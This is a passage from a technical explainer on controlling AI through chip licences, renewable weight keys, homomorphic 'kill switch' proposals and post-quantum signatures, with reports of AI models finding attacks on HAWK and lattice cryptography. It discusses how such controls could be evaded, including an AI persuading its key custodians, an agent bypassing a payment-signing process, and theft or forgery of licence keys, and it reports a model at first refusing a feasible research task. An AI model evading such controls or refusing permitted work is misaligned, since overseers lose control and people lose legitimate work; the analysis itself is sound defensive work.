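Whoever issues the licences can shut down a company's or a country's AI chips and models by not issuing new ones. Ansari expects many states to reject such a system because a few chip-producing countries, mainly the United States, would control it. By comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities with the consent of its member states and cannot switch them off remotely.

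If several governments must all sign every operating licence, any one of them can shut chips down by refusing to sign. To prevent abuse by a single government, chips should accept licences from any one of several governments, or licences signed by a majority of them. Accepting a licence from any one government weakens control over dangerous uses, since one lenient government could license everybody.

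Petrie and colleagues also suggest a "bill of rights" that lets chips do some work without a licence, such as running approved models or working in small clusters. This would give the issuer less power over owners. But the rights would be permanent, and it would be hard to make owners install corrections, so a loophole could remain for the life of the chip. An approved model might also turn out to be dangerous years later.

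Honest owners could lose service too. A network failure could stop licences from arriving, and if the regulator lost its signing keys, every chip would eventually stop working permanently. Petrie proposes licences that last for days, emergency delivery by satellite or on storage devices, and backup keys in several places. A 30-day licence lets a hospital's chips keep running through a month-long outage, but it also gives a smuggler up to a month of use, and each backup key adds another that could be stolen.

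Theft of the private signing key would be especially serious because the matching public key is built into the chip's circuits. The regulator could not replace the public key on existing chips, so a thief could keep making valid licences for them. Petrie therefore suggests requiring signatures from several parties and using different keys for different batches of chips.

The owner also has physical access to the chip and plenty of time to attack it, like the server operators who can reach the memory bus. Petrie argues that the off-switch only needs to prevent unauthorized use of large numbers of chips, 10,000 or more. An owner who spends weeks cutting the security blocks out of one chip still cannot train a frontier model with it.

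Ansari agrees that such attacks scale badly, even for governments, and thinks licensing could work if cheating costs more than complying and leaves evidence for inspectors. This standard is reasonable for physical attacks, but it does not help against a firmware flaw, a stolen signing key or a backdoor added at the factory, any of which could unlock thousands of chips at once. Ansari considers the factory backdoor the more serious threat from governments.

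### Weights that need a new key

An AI developer cannot license other people's chips but can control the key to its own model. In the earlier licensing example, the serving program had to request the key again once it had used up its daily quota. Daily renewal would also let the developer withdraw the release agent's model if it turned out to be dangerous. The developer could refuse the next request, and the agent would stop working within a day.

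In an early demonstration in November 2023, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used an Intel processor's security module to restrict unauthorized use of a model, according to an article republished by CNAS (2024).

The limit works only because the program erases the key on time, since encryption itself does not make keys expire. Suppose one of the model's weights is 42 and the developer encrypts it by adding the key 37, which gives 79. The next month, the developer sends a new copy encrypted with the key 58, which gives 100. Anyone who kept the 79 and the 37 can still subtract to get 42.

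Someone who has copied the decrypted weights does not need a key to run the model. If an administrator has saved them, for instance after an attack on the memory hardware, refusing all later keys has no effect on that copy.

Copying is less of a threat to chip licences, because a copied licence does not create another working chip. Petrie and colleagues propose combining the two methods. Licensed chips would release a powerful model's weights only when encrypted for other approved chips. If the weights leaked unencrypted anyway, people could run them on older chips that need no licence.

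Renewable keys can still stop customers who have not copied the weights. They also let the developer withhold future versions from a customer who has.

### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

Fully homomorphic encryption could keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result that only the key holder can read.

In a toy version, the secret key is 997. To encrypt a digit, its owner adds a random multiple of 10 and a random multiple of 997:

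2 → 2 + 20 + 5 × 997 = 5,007
4 → 4 + 30 + 8 × 997 = 8,010

To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 997 and reads the last digit of the remainder. For 5,007 the remainder is 22, so the digit is 2.

A neural network mostly multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. Suppose a customer encrypts the inputs 2 and 4 and sends them to a server whose model has the weights 2 and 1. The server does not have the key, but it can calculate

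2 × 5,007 + 1 × 8,010 = 18,024

The customer divides this by 997, gets a remainder of 78, and reads the answer, 8. This is correct, because 2 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 8.

If the weights are encrypted too, the server has to multiply encrypted numbers together. The product of 5,007 and 8,010 is 40,106,070. Dividing by 997 leaves a remainder of 748, which ends in 8, as it should for 2 × 4. Multiplying by 8,010 again should give a number that decrypts to 2, because 8 × 4 is 32. Instead, dividing the new product by 997 leaves 507, which ends in 7.

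The answer is wrong because the random multiples of 10 also get multiplied, and after two multiplications they are larger than the key. Practical schemes use much larger numbers and regularly refresh the encrypted values by running the decryption procedure in encrypted form. This removes the accumulated randomness without revealing the data, but it takes a lot of computation. Networks also contain steps other than adding and multiplying, and programmers have to approximate these steps or handle them with slower methods.

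These costs still make TEEs the more practical choice for running AI models at scale.

### Someone has to decrypt the answers

Homomorphic encryption usually protects a customer's data from the server. The customer holds the key, so the encryption does not restrict what the customer does with the answers. *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a forum proposal, would instead use it to confine a powerful AI. The AI would train and run entirely in encrypted form, and several custodians would each hold a share of the key. A minimum number of them would have to cooperate to send the AI a question or read its answer.

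If decryption required any three of five key shares, custodians who saw signs of danger could destroy three. The remaining two shares could not decrypt anything, so the AI could no longer communicate with anyone. The proposal would also hide the assembled key inside an obfuscated program, whose workings remain secret even from the person running it. Its author expects the extra computation to make the system uncompetitive with ordinary AI.

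One commenter objects that a physical switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would do nearly the same job. The author replies that a thief could not use stolen encrypted weights, whereas a power switch does nothing about stolen copies. This advantage addresses the main weakness of renewable keys, because the server never holds the decrypted weights.

Another commenter points out that people have to see the decrypted output to judge whether the AI is dangerous, which makes them the most vulnerable part of the scheme. The AI could persuade them to trust it or give them something harmful that looks useful. The author agrees and calls the scheme a marginal improvement over a physical switch.

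An AI agent would make the custodians' job much harder. If the company ran its release agent this way, every command to open a file or run a test would be an encrypted output, which the custodians would have to decrypt before a tool could carry it out. A release that took 200 commands would need 200 decisions. The custodians could have a program approve the commands, but then the encryption would restrict the agent only as much as that program did. If they checked each command themselves, they would probably soon start approving them without reading them.

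## Quantum-resistant signatures for long-lived hardware keys

A licensed chip checks its licences with a public key built into its circuits, and that key has to stay secure for as long as the chip works. A large enough quantum computer could calculate the regulator's private key from the public one. The computer's owner could then sign licences for every chip that uses that public key.

### What a quantum computer would break

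A quantum computer stores data in qubits, each of which can hold a combination of 0 and 1 until measured. It would be no faster than an ordinary computer at most tasks, but Shor's algorithm, from 1994, would let it factor large numbers quickly. A version of the algorithm also finds elliptic-curve private keys.

The toy RSA key from the first section has the public number 33. To factor it, take the powers of 5 and keep the remainders after division by 33. They are 5, 25, 26, 31, 23, 16, 14, 4, 20 and 1, after which the sequence repeats, so the cycle has length 10. Halfway through it, the fifth power leaves 23. The neighbours of 23 are 22 and 24. The largest number that divides both 22 and 33 is 11, and the largest that divides both 24 and 33 is 3. These are the two factors. (Some starting numbers fail, and one then tries another.)

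An ordinary computer can do every step quickly except finding the length of the cycle. For a 600-digit number, the cycle is far too long to list. A quantum computer calculates the powers for a combination of many exponents. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then turns the repetition in these powers into a pattern that a measurement can reveal.

Keys without such structure are much safer. Grover's algorithm speeds up a search through all possible keys, but only reduces the number of steps to its square root. Finding a 256-bit encryption key would still take about 2¹²⁸ steps, and sharing the search among 100 machines would make it only 10 times faster. Hash functions are similarly resistant. NIST therefore does not require agencies to replace all their cryptography. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST believes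 that its approved symmetric methods (those with a single shared key) meet at least its lowest level of quantum security if they offer 128 bits of ordinary security.

### How large a machine, and when

Qubits make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve key would take 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, which are basic three-qubit operations. On superconducting hardware, the attack would take a few minutes and fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates. The researchers, most of them at Google, withheld the details of the attack but published a zero-knowledge proof that they had circuits of this size.

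Estimates of the qubits needed to break 2,048-bit RSA have fallen even faster. *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026) lists papers whose figures drop from 20 million physical qubits to less than a million and then to 100,000. The last figure comes from the start-up Iceberg Quantum, and ExecutiveBiz's *How to Prepare Your Organization for Q-Day* reports that its machine would need up to a week. Ivezic (2026), in *Alice & Bob*, reports that in October 2026 the company Alice & Bob estimated three days with 22,593 "cat qubits", which suppress one kind of error by design. These estimates assume different hardware, so qubit counts alone do not show which machine would be easiest to build.

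Nobody has yet built a quantum computer that can break a key. ITPro's *Google just revised its ‘Q-Day’ timeline* reports a warning from Google that one could exist as soon as 2029, while most experts expect one in the mid-2030s. ExecutiveBiz describes 2029 as Google's deadline for moving its own systems to new cryptography, which is a more cautious claim than a forecast. IBM plans to build a large error-corrected quantum computer by 2029, but it may not be large enough to break a key.

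An attacker with time to spare could use a less reliable quantum computer. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) splits the attack on one elliptic-curve key into 102 shorter runs, each with 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. Measured by qubits multiplied by gates, the largest run is 3.87 times smaller than in a standard design, so the machine can have a higher error rate. The total work is 8.79 times greater, but an attacker has years to break a key built into a chip, compared with minutes to steal from a payment in progress.

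### Keys that cannot be replaced

If quantum computers arrive sooner than expected, the company can replace the release manager's public key at the registry in an afternoon, but it cannot do this with a key in a chip's circuits or read-only memory. Babbush and colleagues list firmware updates, secure boot and passwordless login among the uses of elliptic-curve cryptography. The device would accept a forged signature as genuine, so a forger could authorize anything the key controls.

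On the timetable Ansari cites, licensed AI chips would spread in the early 2030s and still be working when many experts expect the first quantum computer that could forge their licences. Petrie proposes including some security blocks that use shared secret bits instead of signatures, which would offer partial protection.

Encrypted model weights are already at risk from future quantum computers. A key server sends a model's key encrypted with the program's public key. An attacker can record that message now, copy the encrypted weights, and store both. Years later, a quantum computer could recover the program's private key, which the attacker could use to decrypt the model's key and, with that key, the weights. Tessera's offline packages have the same weakness because they use RSA encryption.

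ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* reports that the US National Security Agency calls the two threats "harvest now, decrypt later" and "trust now, exploit later". They set different deadlines. A quantum-resistant method for delivering keys protects only messages sent after the change, so a developer whose weights will still be sensitive in ten years should already be using one. Signatures can be replaced later, as long as every verifier has stopped accepting the old kind by the time the quantum computer exists. If a chip cannot change its key, the replacement has to be made before the chip's design is finished.

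### Signing with hashes

Leslie Lamport's one-time signature scheme, from the 1970s, needs only a hash function. For a 256-bit hash, the signer creates two random 32-byte secrets for each bit position, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. The public key is the list of hashes of all 512 secrets, and its size is 512 × 32 = 16,384 bytes. To sign a file, the signer hashes it and reveals, for each bit of the hash, the secret that stands for that bit. The signature is 256 × 32 = 8,192 bytes. The verifier hashes each revealed secret and compares the result with the public key.

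To forge a signature on another file, an attacker needs at least one secret that the signer has not revealed. The public key contains only the hash of that secret, and Shor's algorithm does not help reverse a hash function.

The scheme fails if the signer uses the same key twice. The toy hash from the first section, written with six bits, gives these values:

| Word | Hash | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| ship | 19 | 010011 |
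| skip | 22 | 010110 |
| slip | 23 | 010111 |

If the manager signs "ship" and "skip" with one key, the two signatures together reveal both secrets for each of the fourth and sixth positions. An attacker can combine the fourth secret from "skip", the sixth from "ship", and the four that the signatures share to sign "slip", a word the manager never approved.

### From one key to a million

A signer who needs many signatures can create many one-time keys and combine them in a tree. Suppose a toy tree has four keys, whose hashes are 12, 34, 56 and 78. Joining the first two hashes gives 1234, which leaves a remainder of 70 when divided by 97. The other pair gives 52 in the same way. Joining 70 and 52 gives 7052, which leaves 68. This last value, the root, is the only public key the verifier has to store. To prove that the second key belongs to the tree, the signer supplies 12 and 52. The verifier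 combines 12 with 34, the second key's hash, to get 70, then combines 70 with 52 to get 68.

LMS and XMSS, two standard schemes, work this way. A tree with 20 levels above the keys holds 1,048,576 one-time keys, and each signature needs only 20 extra hashes to connect its key to the root.

Both schemes also shorten the one-time signature by replacing pairs of secrets with hash chains. In a common version, the signer hashes a secret 15 times and publishes the result. To sign the digit 9, the signer reveals the value after 9 hashes, and the verifier applies the remaining 6. Anyone could hash that value once more to turn the 9 into a 10, so the signer also signs a checksum that falls when a digit rises. To lower the checksum, a forger would have to reverse a hash.

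Signing twice with such a key is worse than doing so in Lamport's scheme, because an attacker can start each chain from the lower of two revealed values. With 67 chains of this length, the attacker could then forge a signature for roughly 1 in 30 billion altered packages. A computer that tests 10 million variants a second would find one in about an hour.

The signer must therefore keep a record of which keys it has used. Lie and Marsh (2026) warn in *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* that a crash or a backup can restore an old record. They recommend discarding any key that might have been used, even though this wastes signatures. Two servers that share a tree must also agree on which server uses which key. These are problems of freshness, like the dropped memory writes in DDRop. The NSA advises keeping the record inside hardware such as an HSM.

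SLH-DSA doesn't require a record of which keys have been used. It uses a very large tree of trees, with at least 2⁶³ keys at the bottom, and chooses one of these keys pseudorandomly for each signature. Repeats are rare, and the bottom keys use a method that can tolerate a few. Its signatures are long, however, and signing is slow. In *Signature Placement in Post-Quantum TLS Certificate Hierarchies*, Delgado (2026) found that using SLH-DSA in a web server's own certificate slowed connections by orders of magnitude, because the server has to sign something for every visitor. Connections stayed much faster when only certificates higher in the chain used it. SLH-DSA therefore suits a root key, which signs rarely. According to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the agency is also drafting versions for keys that will make only a limited number of signatures.

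### Signing with lattices

ML-DSA, NIST's general-purpose replacement for RSA and elliptic-curve signatures, relies on equations with small errors. Suppose the private numbers are x = 2 and y = 1, and all arithmetic keeps remainders after division by 97. Then 12x + 45y is 69 and 71x + 30y is 75. The signer adds a secret error of 1 to each and publishes 70 and 76 along with the four multipliers. An attacker who solves the published equations with school algebra gets x = 60 and y = 61 instead of 2 and 1, because solving them turns the small errors into large ones.

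An attacker could solve the toy version by trying every pair of small numbers. El-Hadedy and Hwu (2026), in *WEPWAWET-CORE*, give the relation in ML-DSA as

t = A·s₁ + s₂

where A and t are public and s₁ and s₂ are private. In the smallest version, ML-DSA-44, s₁ contains 1,024 numbers between −2 and 2, which allows about 10⁷¹⁶ combinations. The possible values of A·s₁ form a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding s₁ means finding the grid point near t. Nobody has published a practical way to do this on an ordinary or a quantum computer, although Anthropic disclosed a theoretical quantum attack on the underlying mathematics in November 2026.

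The signer picks a random mask y and hashes the message together with a rounded copy of A·y to get a challenge c, then publishes c and z = y + c·s₁. The verifier calculates A·z − c·t, which equals A·y except for the small term c·s₂. A short hint in the signature lets the verifier round this to the same value the signer used, and so get the same hash. If z is so large that it might reveal something about s₁, the signer starts again with a new mask. ML-DSA-44 needs 4.25 attempts on average.

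An attacker who learns y can calculate s₁ from the published signature. The secret number k had the same role in the ECDSA signatures that TEE.fail attacked. Replacing ECDSA with ML-DSA therefore doesn't make it safe to sign in memory that an attacker can observe.

### Sizes and speeds

The sizes below follow from NIST's standards for the new schemes, with Lamport's scheme and today's methods for comparison.

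| Scheme | Public key (bytes) | Signature (bytes) | Signatures per key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 (elliptic curve) | 32 | 64 | No practical limit |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | 384 | 384 | No practical limit |
| Lamport, 256-bit hash | 16,384 | 8,192 | 1 |
| LMS, 192-bit hash, 20 levels, long chains | 48 | 1,140 | 1,048,576 |
| XMSS, 192-bit hash, 20 levels | 52 | 1,732 | 1,048,576 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 1,312 | 2,420 | No practical limit |
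| ML-DSA-87 | 2,592 | 4,627 | No practical limit |
| SLH-DSA-128s (smallest) | 32 | 7,856 | 2⁶⁴ |
| SLH-DSA-256f (largest) | 64 | 49,856 | 2⁶⁴ |

Even the longest signature hardly matters in a software package of many megabytes. Size is a bigger problem for a chip licence that a 40,000-transistor security block has to check, since ML-DSA-87's public key alone has 20,736 bits. LMS would be easier to fit because its public key is short and checking a signature takes little more than hashing. Even so, Petrie's 10,000 blocks per chip would probably have to be larger or share a verifier, and sharing would leave an attacker with fewer verifiers to defeat.

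Speed is rarely an obstacle. El-Hadedy and Hwu report a median of 0.89 milliseconds for an ML-DSA-44 signature in software on a small Arm processor, and about 0.1 milliseconds on dedicated hardware. Their own design, for spacecraft, generates the key inside the signing hardware and stops the main processor from reading it. Each signature takes 0.53 milliseconds of the processor's time. Two test nodes exchanged 3,575 signed messages and accepted all of them. ML-DSA-87, the version the NSA requires, needs more computation per signature.

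### What the NSA requires

The NSA's *Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024) lists the algorithms permitted in national security systems, which include military command and classified networks. ML-DSA-87 is approved for signing anything, LMS and XMSS are approved only for signing software and firmware, and SLH-DSA is not approved for any use. CNSA 2.0 also requires ML-KEM-1024 for agreeing on keys and AES-256 for encryption.

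| Date | Requirement | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | New purchases must comply with CNSA 2.0 | National security |
| 31 December 2030 | Owners must phase out equipment that cannot support CNSA 2.0 | National security |
| 31 December 2030 | Systems must agree on keys with quantum-resistant methods | Other high-value federal systems |
| 31 December 2031 | Systems must use CNSA 2.0 algorithms | National security |
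| 31 December 2031 | Systems must use quantum-resistant signatures | Other high-value federal systems |
| After 2035 | NIST will disallow RSA and elliptic-curve signatures | Systems that follow NIST standards |

The NSA allows exceptions to its dates. *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a White House order from June 2026, sets the rules for other federal systems. None of these requirements binds a private company that sells AI chips to other private companies, but chip makers that also supply the government will probably not want to maintain two designs.

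The NSA treats firmware signatures as more urgent than others because a device often can't change the method it uses to check them. It recommended starting with LMS and XMSS instead of waiting for tested ML-DSA products. Both are hash-based signature schemes, a type cryptographers have studied for a long time, and a manufacturer that signs firmware a few times a month can keep track of the one-time keys they use. A company whose agents sign every commit on several servers would be better off with ML-DSA.

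On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged owners and suppliers to speed up the shift to post-quantum cryptography. It warned that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement", according to The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026).

### Which hardware can check the new signatures

Support is furthest along in roots of trust for new chips. Version 2 of Caliptra requires firmware to carry both an ECDSA signature and a quantum-resistant one, either LMS or ML-DSA-87, so an attacker would have to forge both. Its fuses hold only hashes of the public keys, so the larger keys need no extra fuses. OpenTitan's ROM can check signatures made with SPHINCS+, the forerunner of SLH-DSA. ITPro reports that Google is adding ML-DSA to the chain of checks that Android 17 performs at startup.

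Ordinary PCs and servers are behind in adopting quantum-resistant signatures. In April 2026, *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Yao and Brogan, 2026) proposed changes to the UEFI standard that would prepare Secure Boot for these signatures. The industry group had not approved the changes and told manufacturers not to build products from the document. One change would store a hash of each certificate in the db list, because whole quantum-resistant certificates take up too much memory. Another would let firmware tell the operating system which signature methods it supports.

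Boot programs could also carry both an RSA and an ML-DSA signature, so that old and new PCs could start the same file. The firmware would accept the file if either signature matched an approved certificate. But an attacker who could forge RSA signatures would get past the check on any PC whose db list still contained an RSA certificate. The ML-DSA signature would protect a PC only after someone removed the RSA certificates from that list, and the slow revocation of the vulnerable shims suggests that this could take years.

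The UEFI proposals leave measured boot to the Trusted Computing Group. Infineon's SLB 9672, a TPM on sale since 2022, uses XMSS to check its own firmware updates, but it signs its record of the boot with an RSA or elliptic-curve key. Someone with a quantum computer could therefore forge the record even though the TPM's firmware was secure.

TEE attestation has the same weakness. The Intel and AMD servers that TEE.fail attacked sign their reports with ECDSA. An attacker with a quantum computer could calculate the manufacturer's private root key from its public certificate and forge reports without touching a server. Fixing this requires quantum-resistant keys in the chips, a new certificate chain for those keys, and key servers that reject the old certificates. A chip that can sign only with ECDSA would have to be replaced.

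### Quantum resistance as AI governance

*Quantum Event Horizon*, an essay on Futurium, a European Commission discussion site, proposes "Quantum-Resistant Constitutional AI". Constitutional AI trains a model to follow written principles. The essay predicts AI agents with quantum capabilities within three to five years and warns that they could search for loopholes in those principles. It calls for principles with more formal verification and for quantum-secure mechanisms to enforce them, but does not describe how to build either. It also acknowledges that a superintelligent agent might get around them.

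Securing the enforcement mechanisms against quantum computers is sensible, and ML-DSA or LMS can already do it for signatures. Loopholes in a model's principles are a different problem. The principles contain no private key for Shor's algorithm to find, and a quantum-resistant signature does not make a vague word such as "harm" any clearer. If a company signed the file of principles with ML-DSA-87, the signature would show that nobody had changed the file, but not that the model followed it.

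In the earlier bound on unauthorized effects, better signatures reduce only the chance of forgery. If the release agent had access to a suitable quantum computer and the registry accepted RSA, that chance would rise from almost nothing to nearly 1. Switching to ML-DSA would bring it back down. The switch would not reduce the chances of another route, a faulty verifier or a mistaken approval, which came to 0.0012 in that example, and the new code could raise them at first. The NSA notes that more security products fail through errors in implementation or configuration than through weak algorithms.

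*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a payment system that can sign AI agents' payments with ML-DSA-44. Before signing, it checks eight rules, including spending limits and a list of approved recipients, and refers unusual payments to a person for review. Wang states that the guarantee is void if an agent can call the signing function directly. The recommended set-up therefore runs the rules and the signing code in a separate process, which reads the payment itself and will not sign a bare hash. An agent that bypassed this process could still obtain valid ML-DSA signatures on unapproved payments.

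## AI-found attacks on the mathematics behind the keys

A key can restrain an AI only as long as the AI cannot practically compute it. The claim that no intelligence can break cryptography assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard. Nobody has proved that they are, and in 2026 AI models began finding shortcuts to some of them. None of the published attacks can forge the signatures that careful companies rely on today, but they make it riskier to depend on a single signature scheme for ten years.

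Westerbaan (2023), in *Hypothetical scenario; Post AI cryptography?*, pointed out that cryptographers have previously misjudged how hard some problems are, but that if a problem has no solution much faster than the known ones, even a future AI cannot find one. Nobody knows which of the problems used today have no such solution. People trust a scheme mainly because experts have tried for years to break it and failed, and AI can now make many more attempts in much less time.

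The earlier bound on unauthorized effects put the chance of forgery at 2⁻¹²⁸, which assumes that nobody has a shortcut. If the company thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that somebody does, it should use that figure instead. Forgery then adds as much risk as verifier faults did in the earlier example.

### An overlooked symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a quantum-resistant signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard. Like ML-DSA, it relies on grids of points called lattices. Its private key is a set of arrows that describe a lattice, and its public key gives only the arrows' lengths and the angles between them.

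In a two-dimensional toy version, the private arrows are (2, 1) and (1, 1). Their squared lengths are 5 and 2, and multiplying them together (2 × 1 + 1 × 1) gives 3, which fixes the angle. The public key is therefore 5, 3 and 2. The attacker knows that the arrows describe an ordinary square grid, so some combination of *a* copies of the first arrow and *b* copies of the second must have length 1:

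5a² + 6ab + 2b² = 1

One solution is a = 1 and b = −1, and another is a = 1 and b = −2. These two combinations are at right angles, so the attacker can use them as axes and work out the arrows (2, −1) and (1, −1). These arrows are a mirror image of the private key, with the same lengths and angle, and they work equally well.

Finding such short arrows is easy in two dimensions, but HAWK-512, the smaller of the two versions proposed for use, has 1,024 dimensions. According to The Hacker News (2026), Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had shown that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of the grid (a way of moving the grid onto itself) would need to search only about half as many dimensions. They did not have a symmetry that worked for HAWK and said their result did not affect the scheme.

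Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, found a symmetry in HAWK. HAWK builds its arrows from polynomials, and the symmetry comes from replacing x with −x, so that 3 + 5x + 2x² becomes 3 − 5x + 2x². *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) reports how much computation the attack needs for the two proposed versions. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) gives the figures for HAWK-256, a practice target that nobody proposed for use.

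| Version | Operations before | Operations after | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | 8 × 10³¹ |

Straznickas and Weis recovered a HAWK-256 key in a few hours on one server. A computation that takes three hours with the new method would have taken about 23,000 years with the old one. Breaking HAWK-512 is still impractical. The 2¹⁰⁸ steps required would take more than 3,000 years even if everyone on Earth contributed a 128-core processor, as in the earlier key-guessing example.

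HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos found, developed and verified the attack with about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on organising the work. Two copies of the model investigated the main idea, and one dismissed it as infeasible before the other made it work.

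Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. HAWK would have needed keys twice as long to regain its strength, which would have removed much of its appeal. The designers withdrew it in July, and NIST recorded the withdrawal on its status page. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, incorrectly reports that NIST pulled HAWK from consideration.

Candidates also failed before AI could do this kind of work. SIKE, another scheme in NIST's process, turned out to be breakable in an hour on a laptop. Now someone without specialist knowledge can direct an AI to find such an attack for the price of a few months of an expert's time. The company would probably notice if its release agent spent $100,000 on lattice research instead of fixing bugs. But once an attack is public, an agent only has to run it, and Anthropic published demonstration code for the attack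 on HAWK.

Mythos also sped up an attack on AES, the cipher that protects server memory and much else, by a factor of 200 to 800. The attack works only on a version of AES-128 with 7 of its 10 rounds of scrambling, and it needs about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. Mythos at first refused to look for a better attack because it considered the task impossible, and a researcher had to insist. Two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct.

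### Structured lattices

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography containing results found by Claude models it had not released. The most prominent describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind ML-DSA and ML-KEM, NIST's standards for signatures and agreeing on keys.

Both standards use structured lattices to save space. In an unstructured scheme, every number in the public grid of multipliers is independent. In a structured scheme, one row determines the rest. A toy block might start with the row (2, 5, 1). To get the next row, shift everything to the right and move the last number to the front with its sign reversed:

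(2, 5, 1) → (−1, 2, 5) → (−5, −1, 2)

Three numbers therefore describe a block of nine numbers. In ML-DSA, 256 numbers describe a block of 65,536. This makes keys shorter and calculations faster, but gives an attacker a pattern to exploit.

The cr.yp.to blog (2026) quotes the designers of Kyber, which became ML-KEM, as writing that the best known attacks on its underlying problem did not use this structure. Anthropic's algorithm uses it but is much slower than the old attacks at the sizes in use, so the designers' statement still holds at those sizes.

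### Faster in theory and slower in practice

The new algorithm is asymptotically faster, meaning it takes fewer steps once the problem is large enough. Suppose an old method takes 2^(n/2) steps on a problem of size n, and a new one takes n^(8 log₂ n). These formulas are invented, but the second has the same general form as Anthropic's result.

| Size n | Old method | New method | Faster |
|---|---|---|---|
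| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2⁵¹² | Old |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2⁸⁰⁰ | Old |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2¹¹⁵² | New |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | New |

The new method is faster than the old one for keys of size 4,096, but neither could ever finish at that size. For keys of size 256, the new method is slower by a factor of 2³⁸⁴, so users of those keys have lost no security.

The actual standards, ML-DSA and ML-KEM, have further protection because the algorithm's advantage appears only as the blocks get larger. Both standards always use blocks of size 256, and their stronger versions add more blocks instead.

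Anthropic had shared the results on 16 November with several members of what became the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 researchers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions of either standard. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) prints the number as "21000" because the exponent lost its formatting, and it gives the unit as qubits instead of operations. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) mentions a 302-digit figure, which fits 2¹⁰⁰⁰.

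Breaking an elliptic-curve key would take about 90 million of the most resource-intensive quantum operations, according to the Google-led estimate in the previous section. Someone who kept elliptic curves because of the news about lattices would therefore be keeping the scheme that a quantum computer could break far more easily.

### How much confidence is left

CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon but does not know whether the improvements will matter at practical sizes. Anthropic still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key methods available. But it has less long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and are slightly faster than exponential. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis,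 a conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

The other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* says they show how solving one lattice problem can help solve another, and refine estimates of how well existing techniques work. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on mainstream unstructured schemes, using either classical or quantum computers. CIRG treats this as meaningful evidence that the schemes are secure. It asks AI companies to report which systems their models failed to break and how much effort they spent, since a failed attack is informative only if people know how hard someone tried.

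*A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) solves a problem closely related to the noisy equations behind unstructured-lattice cryptography. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol found the main result in July in conversation with the paper's author. The algorithm does not break those equations because it needs far more quantum samples than known methods can produce from them. It could become an attack if someone found a version that needs fewer samples or a way to produce more.

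*Anthropics AI finds weak spot in future encryption* (Anews, 2026) reports that Anthropic published machine-checked proofs with its papers. Such proofs are useful in this field. In 2024 a researcher named Chen announced a quantum attack on lattices, and reviewers found a fatal mistake in its ninth step, according to *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2024). A proof checker would have rejected that step. But a correct theorem about an algorithm's speed does not show whether the algorithm threatens a real key, and CIRG had to estimate that separately.

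### RSA and the government's warnings

AI is also improving attacks on older methods. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* reports that a 23 November paper used AI to make a quantum attack on 2,048-bit RSA more efficient.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies said jointly that recent AI advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to the cryptography in use. The same day, the NSA said separately that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Both statements can be true, though ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* treats them as a disagreement. For example, a weakness in one little-used method would affect some systems without threatening most of them.

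NIST (2026) reviewed Anthropic's results and said on 3 December that it remained confident in its quantum-resistant standards. It urged organisations to adopt them faster. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will also publish an earlier timetable for retiring RSA and elliptic curves, but has not given new dates.

### Requiring two kinds of signature

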